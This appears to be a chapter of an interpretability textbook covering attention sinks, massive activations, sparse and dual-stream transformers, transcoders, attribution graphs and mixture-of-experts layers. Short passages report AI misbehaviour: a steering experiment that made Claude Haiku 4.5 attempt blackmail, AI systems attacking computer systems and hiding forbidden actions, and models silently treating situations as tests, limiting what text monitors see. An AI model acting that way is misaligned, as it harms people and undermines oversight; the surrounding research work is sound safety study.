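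Massive activations distort lens readings because normalization shrinks all the other coordinates. Suppose a residual stream vector has 4,096 coordinates, one with a value of 2,000 and the rest with a typical size of 1. The root mean square is about 31, so RMSNorm turns the large coordinate into 64 and the others into about 0.03. Two different tokens with the same large coordinate therefore become almost identical vectors. Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities close to 1 between such tokens in Llama 2 7B. A logit lens applied to them in the middle layers will therefore return nearly the same list of words on any text. The model's own output is not affected because the late layers cancel the large values first.

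The same tokens usually serve as attention sinks, which distort attention maps. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that in GPT-2 small, tokens in the later half of a 40-token text give the first position 56% of their attention, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11. The heads usually copy little from that position because its value vector is so small, even though a plot of the attention weights makes the first word look by far the most important.

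### How GPT-2 small makes its sink

GPT-2's query bias $b_Q$ favours the same sources at every destination, because it adds the term

$$b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$$

to the score of source $j$, before the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the first position's advantage to its position vector. The first MLP layer turns this vector into very large values in a few coordinates. In most later layers, the key matrices then map those coordinates onto the direction of the query bias. The researchers tested each step by changing it during a run:

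| Change | Average attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Set the key weights for the three largest coordinates to zero | 0.367 |
| Skip all MLP layers | 0.283 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |

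If these heads spread their attention evenly, the first position would get about 0.034 of it. The last two changes therefore remove the sink entirely, and the word itself has almost no effect. Without the query bias, the first position still gets about seven times an even share, so Ran-Milo and colleagues go too far in calling every component of the circuit necessary.

None of these parts is necessary for sinks in general, since models without query biases or without position vectors also have sinks. The experiments show how the trained GPT-2 produces its sink, but not whether it would have developed a sink in some other way if trained without one of these parts.

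### One layer or many?

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced massive activations to a single block. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, their main example, this is layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's activations are comparable to those of other tokens. In layer 7, the normalization before the MLP amplifies the first token unusually strongly, because the token is large in the coordinates where the learned scales $\gamma$ are large. The MLP then increases it much further. Attention sinks appear in the next layer. From then on, the first token's vector has nearly the same length and direction across prompts.

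Sun and colleagues explain how one MLP layer can produce massive activations. A gated neuron's two input vectors are usually close to perpendicular, but in the neurons responsible for massive activations they are almost parallel. Because the neuron multiplies its two dot products, and Swish changes large positive inputs very little, the activation is roughly proportional to the square of one dot product. A dot product ten times as large therefore produces about a hundred times the activation. Several coordinates become large together because they share the same trigger direction.

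The single-layer account describes the Qwen and Llama models well, but models with other designs can develop large activations in other ways. Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing the MLP layer in some of them. A model with ungated GELU neurons reached a largest activation of 3,369, close to the gated model's 3,818. Models with linear layers or extra attention layers in place of the MLPs reached more than 600, but their activations built up over several layers. Baroni and colleagues attribute the sharpest growth in GPT-2 Medium to attention in layer 3 rather than to an MLP.

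### Separating sinks from massive activations

Because massive activations and attention sinks usually occur at the same tokens, it is natural to assume that one requires the other. Sun and colleagues tested this by changing other parts of the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
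| Extra normalization on each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A tanh function instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Heads of size 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The models in the second and third rows have small activations but many sinks. The model in the last row has few sinks, and its activations are ten times as large as the standard model's. So large activations and frequent sinks can each occur without the other.

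Sun and colleagues conclude that the pre-norm design links extreme activations to attention sinks. A pre-norm block doesn't limit how much a layer can add to the residual stream, so extreme values can build up. Normalization then turns the affected tokens into nearly constant vectors, which heads can easily learn to attend to. An extra normalization on each layer's output limits the build-up. The tanh version of normalization acts on each coordinate separately, so one large coordinate can't shrink the others. With either change, the first token still becomes a sink by other means.

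They also conclude that models can lose either phenomenon without performing worse. Qiu and colleagues disagree, at least about the extreme values. They argue that these values are useful because a large coordinate lets a model shrink all the other coordinates after normalization. When they replaced normalization with a tanh function in a 2-billion-parameter model, its loss was 2.216, compared with 1.964 for the standard model. Its perplexity was therefore almost 30% higher, whereas Sun and colleagues found no difference. Capping activations at 100 during training made the standard model diverge, but capping them at 1,000 raised its loss by only 0.006.

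The learning rate may explain much of the disagreement about tanh. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0043, but the tanh version was stable only at 0.0005. Sun and colleagues' standard rate was 0.0003, low enough that a less stable design may have performed just as well. If so, normalization and its outliers matter mainly because they permit faster training. This also fits the LayerNorm experiment, in which normalization could be removed from a trained model with little loss of performance.

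Qiu and colleagues' results also suggest that models need the rescaling but not the outliers. When they added explicit gates to the model's attention and normalization layers, the largest activation fell from 6,000 to 430 and the loss improved slightly, from 1.964 to 1.951.

### An explanation from the backward pass

Later layers take in only normalized vectors, so it seems odd that training should make one vector so long. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the gradients. If $g_i$ is the gradient at a head's result for destination $i$, the gradient at the value vector of source $j$ is

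$$\sum_{i \ge j} A_{ij}\, g_i$$

A token receives gradient from each destination in proportion to that destination's attention weight on it. If 1,000 later tokens each attend to the first token with a weight of 0.5, the weights add up to 500. If 500 later tokens each attend to an ordinary token with a weight of 0.001, the weights add up to 0.5. In the models that Chen and colleagues examined, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

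A long residual stream vector reduces the gradient that reaches earlier layers. RMSNorm divides its input by the input's root mean square, so in the backward pass it divides the gradient by the same number. Doubling the vector's length at a token halves the gradient that passes through. On this account, massive activations develop because they limit the gradient from the attention sink.

To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues weakened the gradient in another way. They trained models in which each value vector $v$ is multiplied by

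$$\frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + C}$$

where $C$ is a learned constant. Sink tokens have small value vectors, so this reduces their gradient the most. In a model with 300 million parameters, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average to about 6 times. Massive activations shrank considerably and the sinks remained.

The change also makes the values themselves smaller, which could have caused the result. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another model that used the ordinary values in the forward pass and applied the modification only to the gradients. Massive activations shrank in this model too. This is strong evidence that gradients help cause them, at least in the small Llama-like models tested.

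The last row of Sun and colleagues' table is harder to explain this way, because that model had fewer sinks and much larger activations. But it doesn't clearly contradict the explanation, since the percentage counts heads that pass a threshold and doesn't measure how much gradient the remaining sinks collect over thousands of positions.

### When a task requires a sink

The retraining experiments show that models can do without massive activations. Whether they can do without attention sinks depends on the kind of attention. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) studied a task in which every sequence starts with a fixed token and contains one trigger token at a random later position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the fixed one, and at every other position it must output zero.

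With a single softmax attention layer, any model that comes close enough to solving this task must put almost all its attention on the fixed token at every position except the trigger. Attention weights sum to one, so the model must attend to something even where the output must be zero. If it gives an ordinary token a weight of 0.3 at such a position, the value matrix has to map that token to almost nothing, but it also has to pass on the same token's content at the trigger, and it can't do both. The value matrix can map the fixed token to zero because that token has no content to pass on.

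For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer must have a sink for at least one non-trigger position. The theorem doesn't apply to attention without normalized weights. If a ReLU replaces the softmax, every weight can be zero, and Ran-Milo constructs a model that solves the task perfectly with no attention on the fixed token. Small models trained on the task behaved as predicted.

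Some real heads seem to work like this. Ran-Milo cites one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2 7B that is active on code and attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

Sun and colleagues call attention sinks a learned workaround, and where their result overlaps with the proof that sinks are necessary, the two agree. A gate lets a head output nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to, and the gated model lost most of its sinks with no increase in perplexity.

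They disagree about how far this need explains the sinks in ordinary models. When Sun and colleagues computed the loss only at positions beyond the first 1,023, most sinks disappeared even though the heads still used softmax. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when predicting from short contexts. Either fewer heads in that model needed an off state, or the heads switched off in some way other than attending strongly to the first token. The theorem covers only one artificial task, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

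### Separate streams for attention and MLP layers

Other researchers change the block to make the model easier to interpret. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) keep two running sums at each position. Attention layers add to the token stream, which starts as the embedding, and MLP layers add to the context stream, which starts at zero. Queries, keys and MLP inputs come from the sum of the two, but values come only from the token stream.

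An ordinary residual stream can be split into the same two sums. The new part is the restriction on values, which lets MLP output influence where a head attends but prevents any head from copying it. In a stricter version, the token stream stays equal to the embedding throughout. A head that attends to a word then copies from that word alone, which solves one of the main problems with reading attention maps. The stricter version did not increase the loss, which was 2.66 against 2.67.

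The second restriction limits how heads share information. When heads are fully independent, each head copies from its own slice of the stream's coordinates and writes back to the same slice, and the MLP layers are divided the same way. An intermediate option lets heads exchange information through a single number for each pair of heads. With six heads, this is a table of 36 numbers, which a researcher can read directly.

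| Version | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted mixing | 2.42 | |
| One number per pair of heads, ordinary MLPs | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent heads, ordinary MLPs | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent heads and MLPs | 2.62 | 7.9% |

These percentages understate the increase in loss relative to an ordinary transformer, because all four versions already have two streams. In a separate, shorter experiment, going from one stream to two raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or another 3.5%. Kerce and Fox say their models have 29 million parameters, but the basic configuration they describe has about 23 million. They trained the models on school materials, which are more regular than web text, and warn that the increase in loss may be greater for larger models.

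Setting the token stream to zero in a trained model raised the loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. Kerce and Fox take this as confirmation that the streams have separate functions. But the token stream includes the input words themselves, so removing it was bound to raise the loss more.

The design also rules out the way GPT-2 XL seems to recall facts, since heads can't copy what early MLP layers have added about a subject. A small model trained on school texts may lose little, but it must recall facts in some other way, so its circuits could reveal little about GPT-2's.

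### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) keep the general GPT-2 design but force most weights to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training goes on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

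Researchers at OpenAI trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still solve it when every other unit was fixed at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on general code. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

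The clearest example closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
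3. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value and copies it to the last token, where its sign determines which mark the model predicts.

This is the simplest form of the division between the QK and OV circuits, in which one number determines where to attend and another what to copy.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. A second head attends to a sink unless that average is high enough, so here the sink sets a threshold. Gao and colleagues realized that this average must fall as a list gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. They predicted that the complete model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did.

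Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose the three circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. The bracket circuit's main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find for someone who didn't already know the task.

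### From readable models to ordinary ones

A constrained model can suggest what to look for in an ordinary one, but its circuits may exist only because of the constraints. The bracket experiment offers some evidence that the two kinds of model share a mechanism, since ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. This evidence is indirect because any method that relies on an average would fail in the same way.

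Gao and colleagues also tried to link sparse models to ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model and back at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The translated changes therefore followed directions that the ordinary model uses. This doesn't establish that the ordinary model computes with the same few connections, since many different circuits could use the same direction.

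Findings about single weights seem to carry over least well to ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights can be explained on their own, and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can. Far fewer weights pass the same test in ordinary models, including the 70-million-parameter Pythia. A weight in an ordinary model can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each.

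## Replacing MLP layers with learned features

To explain a model that people already use, researchers can leave its attention layers unchanged and train substitutes for its MLP layers whose units should be easier to interpret than neurons. Training a sparse transformer doesn't directly explain an existing model, because it produces a new one.

### Why researchers looked for other units

Ablation studies usually describe circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) object that components this large play many unrelated roles across different texts. Neurons are much smaller, but in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list three observations that turned researchers away from them. A single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. Models also seem to represent the same concept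 differently from layer to layer and to spread some computations, such as recalling a fact, over many neurons.

If neurons respond to unrelated inputs because of superposition, the layer represents more features than it has neurons, and a wider layer might give each feature its own unit. Researchers therefore train layers with many more units than the original and penalize them for activating more than a few units at a time.

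### Autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$, such as the residual stream after some block, and tries to rebuild it from a few active units:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimizes $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$, where a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer units active. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ have a fixed length so that the autoencoder can't reduce the penalty by making activations smaller and columns longer. Researchers call the units features, but experiments are needed to test whether a unit corresponds to anything the model uses.

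The pentagon from the toy model of superposition shows how this can separate overlapping features. Let the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ be the five pentagon directions and set each bias to −0.31. If the first feature has a value of 1 and the others are absent, the two mixed coordinates become five activations of 0.69, 0, 0, 0 and 0. But the bias also reduces the correct activation from 1 to 0.69. Many newer versions use JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5 and no bias, the first activation would stay at 1.

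An autoencoder describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. If researchers train one autoencoder on the activations before an MLP layer and another on those after it, the layer's nonlinear neurons still lie between the two sets of features. A transcoder avoids this because it approximates the MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so the transcoder's features replace the neurons.

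Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also contribute to later MLP outputs. If $x_\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP, then

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell), \qquad \hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

| Method | Takes in | Imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Any activation | The same activation |
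| Transcoder | The input of one MLP layer | That layer's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The stream at each layer | All MLP outputs, each from features at its own layer and earlier ones |

Training minimizes the total squared difference between $\hat{m}_\ell$ and $m_\ell$, plus the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_{\ell,i}\big)$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the output vectors of feature $i$ into one. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. This brings the penalty closer to a count of active features.

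A model has no unique list of features for these methods to recover. Barez and colleagues discuss sparse autoencoders' dead features, duplicate features and features that vary with the random seed used in training.

### How much the substitute reproduces

Early results with sparse autoencoders were discouraging. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually reduced a language model's text prediction to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits requires such substitutions at many layers, and their errors can accumulate.

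Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features. When it replaced every MLP layer and attention ran normally, the resulting model chose the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. This excludes the easiest tokens, so the figure isn't an agreement rate for ordinary text.

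In the small model, an average of 88 features were active per token, and the normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The transcoder for Haiku, a more capable model, was larger, with 30 million features. It had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

### Building an attribution graph

Since the substitute alone is so often wrong, researchers correct it separately for each prompt they want to explain. They build a local replacement model in four steps:

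1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalization scales and MLP outputs.
2. Replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's features.
3. At every layer and position, add the error $m_\ell - \hat{m}_\ell$ as a constant, so that the total equals the original MLP output.
4. Hold the attention patterns and normalization scales at their recorded values.

The only nonlinear step left is the threshold of each feature. Between one feature's output and another feature's input, everything is a fixed linear map, and the influence of one on the other has an exact value. Suppose a source feature at position $j$ has activation $a_s$ and output vector $d_s$, and a target feature at a later position $i$ has input vector $k_t$. Through a single head, the source contributes

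$$a_s\; k_t^\top \big(A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\big)\, d_s$$

to the target's input, apart from the recorded normalization scales. If both features are at the same position, there is also a direct contribution of $a_s\,(k_t \cdot d_s)$. The edge between the two features is the sum over all such linear paths, including those through several heads, and over all the layers at which the source adds to the stream.

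For example, suppose a source has activation 3 and output vector (1, 2), and a head copies only the second coordinate. With an attention weight of 0.5, the head delivers 0.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 1) per unit of activation, so a target with input vector (1, 1) receives 3 × 1 = 3. If the target's other edges are −1 from a second feature and 0.5 from an error term, its total input is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, and it is active if its threshold is below 2.5.

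The graph has a node for every active feature at every position, every token embedding, every error term and the most likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. To measure influence, they take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $P$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence over paths of every length is

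$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

If one feature supplies 0.5 of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 0.4 of the output token's input, the path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Using absolute values prevents opposing paths from cancelling in this calculation, but two paths whose combined effect is zero can then both look important.

With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes. The researchers then label the remaining features by hand and group those that play the same role on the prompt. For example, they group three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts when it only matters that the word starts with D. None of the automatic methods they tried could replace grouping by hand.

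According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, several groups have since re-implemented attribution graphs for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found several parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one path, which computes the final digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that combination, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and one of them leads to features for sums near 92. Features for sums ending in 95 combine the final digit with the estimated size, and the model answers 95.

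The lookup step is necessary because of how the units work. A feature's input, before the threshold, is a sum of one part from each number plus a constant, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to exceed its threshold. At least one term on the right would then exceed it too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model can avoid this by first detecting particular combinations and then grouping those with the same sum.

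The researchers tested the graph by setting the activations of features in the original model to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features also suppressed the lookup feature and the features for a sum ending in 5, but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the final digit. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, but the model answered 91.

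The experiment supports the claim that the model handles the final digit and the size of the sum separately. It is weaker evidence about the exact calculation, because the intervention makes a transcoder feature's activation negative, which never happens in normal use. This is a stronger change than deleting the feature and may push the model into states it wouldn't otherwise reach.

### Error terms and hidden steps

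On the chosen prompt, the local replacement model always gives the same output as the original model, because the error terms make up any difference. The outputs would match even if no transcoder features were active, since the error terms would then supply the entire MLP outputs. Researchers therefore need to know how much of the output the features explain.

Ameisen and colleagues use a replacement score, which is the share of influence that reaches the output from the prompt's tokens through features alone. They also use a completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, and so gives partial credit for incomplete explanations. In one example, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. An error node has no incoming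 edges, so tracing stops wherever one supplies a large part of the input.

The cross-layer design also shortens explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features in layer 1. But the layer-by-layer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, and the shorter graph can't show this interaction. If the same interaction occurs in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism.

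Training doesn't prevent such mistakes, because it optimizes a transcoder to reproduce the MLP's outputs with few active features, regardless of whether it computes them the same way. If a model combines two features to process a common phrase, a transcoder can lower its sparsity penalty by using one feature for the whole phrase.

The interventions give mixed results on how closely the mechanisms match. Across pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the earlier feature changed the later one. Making the same change in the local replacement model and the original produced effects one layer later with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects, so a single link in a graph is more reliable than a long chain.

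### Explaining where heads attend

In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show what a head copied from "Digital" but not why the head attended to that word. "National" hardly appears to matter in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend. Their interventions can't check this because they also hold attention fixed. A graph could therefore pass these tests and still omit the step that selected the right information.

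The algebra of the QK circuit suggests a way to add this step. If the stream at each position is a sum of feature vectors $d$, each multiplied by its activation $a$, then the attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{p,\,q} a_p\, a_q\; d_p^\top W_{QK}\, d_q$$

The index $p$ runs over the features at the destination and $q$ over those at the source. A large term means that its pair of features raises the score. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its interpretability team publishes, describes a July 2025 method that explains attention patterns through feature interactions and adds those interactions to attribution graphs.

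These explanations are harder to read than those for MLP layers. With a hundred active features at each position, a single attention score has 10,000 terms, and every head has a score for every pair of positions. More attention to one visible position leaves less for the others, so a researcher also has to explain why the head didn't attend to those other positions.

### Which features steer behaviour

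Researchers usually label a feature by the texts that activate it most and the tokens that its output vector promotes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) gives an example where both descriptions mislead. When a model answers a question about the colour of grass, two active features respond to "green" and promote words for green. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other has no effect.

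The two features connect to different later features. The effective one connects to features for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green", while the other connects mainly to features for colour codes in programs. When the researchers asked for the hex code of green and suppressed the second feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

Because virtual weights ignore whether two features are ever active together, the researchers found these links by multiplying the virtual weight $V_{st}$ from source $s$ to target $t$ by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

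$$V_{st}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

If the source always has an activation of 2 when the target is active, a virtual weight of 3 becomes 6. If the two are never active together, the weight becomes 0.

To test whether the links help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from their descriptions. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it had only the texts that most activated each feature. Adding the promoted tokens improved the score to 0.446, and adding the downstream features instead improved it to 0.381. With all three, the score was 0.355.

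Ten groups are a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. But the first score is a reason for caution about feature labels in general, because the usual evidence for a label was hardly better than chance at identifying the feature that affected the answer.

The researchers also tried the method on a blackmail scenario similar to the one used in the J-lens experiments. Of several features related to desperation, only one had downstream links that suggested acting on the desperation. Adding that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail, and adding any of the others did not.

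### Back to neurons, or on to weights

By late 2026, some researchers were arguing that the field had given up on interpreting neurons too soon. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits the image model InceptionV1, where many last-layer neurons had seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of features. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for this model, and proposes as a working hypothesis that language models are similarly interpretable.

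Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neurons in a recent Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated. Another model, given a written description of a neuron, could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active on a passage. However, passages that activated the neuron were compared with random text, which is much easier to rule out than text on a similar subject.

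Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" for two triggers that look unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They interpreted the output vectors with the J-lens, so the count may miss concepts that the lens can't express.

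These findings conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues, whose transcoders beat neurons on every measure in their study, including automatic interpretability scores. The studies used different models and tests, so they don't show which units are better in general. Neurons are part of the original model and need no error terms, which is a clear advantage.

Parameter decomposition also avoids a substitute model, by splitting the weights themselves. One version writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with one input direction $v_c$ and one output direction $u_c$:

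$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad Wx = \sum_c (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

A matrix has many such decompositions, and the aim is to find one in which any given input needs only a few pieces. Take the 2 × 2 identity matrix and suppose that every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1). If the two pieces follow the coordinate axes, every input needs both. If they follow the diagonals, as in

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

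each input needs only one, and a researcher can remove the other without changing the output.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied parameter decomposition to a small language model in 2026 and found that pieces of the value matrix extend across several heads. Transcoders couldn't have produced this finding, because they leave the attention matrices as they are. No one has yet shown that parameter decomposition can explain a model as capable as Haiku, for which attribution graphs already exist.

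### A change of priorities

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain a model completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the Google DeepMind team now prefers problems on which it can measure progress with today's models. One of his examples was research on whether Claude Sonnet recognizes that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

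Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's original goal as understanding neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain. Jack Lindsey wrote on December 3 that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

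Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the quality of transcoders. Claude models and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what had led to this. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who monitor only its text may miss more of what it computes.

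Translating activations into text has proved more tractable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such translations in safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which helped reveal cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Anthropic already uses such tools in its production monitors, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

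## Blocks that depart from the GPT-2 design

The derivations so far assume that every neuron runs on every token, that softmax sets each head's attention pattern, and that a plain running sum connects the layers. Several large open models from 2026 break at least one of these assumptions. Most of the algebra still applies to them, with extra factors that depend on the prompt.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

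A mixture-of-experts layer divides the MLP into many smaller MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. A router scores the experts for that token, and the layer runs the ones with the highest scores. If $S(x)$ is the selected set and $g_e(x)$ is the weight that the router gives expert $e$, the layer adds

$$m = m_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{e \in S(x)} g_e(x) \sum_n a_{e,n}(x)\, v_{e,n}$$

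where $a_{e,n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ in expert $e$, $v_{e,n}$ is its output vector, and $m_{\text{shared}}$ comes from experts that run on every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models with such layers. The smaller one, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token.

The output is still a sum over neurons, so direct logit attribution works once each neuron's score includes the router weight. Freezing also requires holding the router's choices fixed. Those choices can change abruptly, unlike anything in GPT-2. Suppose a layer runs only the highest-scoring expert, and the top two scores are 2.01 and 2.00. A small change to the residual stream that raises the second score by 0.02 then replaces every active neuron in the layer. Attribution patching misses this switch because gradients only reflect how the current expert would respond.

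Virtual weights are also less informative when a model routes tokens to experts, because a large weight may connect two neurons that never run at the same position. The 48-billion-parameter test model in *Attention Residuals* (2026), a report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot, runs 8 of 256 routed experts per token, plus one shared expert. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each routed expert runs on one token in 32. If the choices in different layers are also independent, two neurons in routed experts of different layers both run on only about one token in 1,000.

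In the first few blocks of DeepSeek V4, a fixed hash function selects the experts from the token's identity alone. A researcher can therefore list, without running the model, which neurons each vocabulary token will use in these blocks. But this routing complicates activation patching. If we copy the residual stream at "Louvre" to the position of "Colosseum" before one of these blocks, the experts for "Colosseum" will process it unless we also change the token given to the hash function.

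### Linear attention

A softmax head needs the keys and values of every earlier token. Linear attention keeps a single matrix of fixed size instead. In its simplest form,

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top, \qquad r_i = S_i q_i = \sum_{j \le i} (k_j \cdot q_i)\, v_j$$

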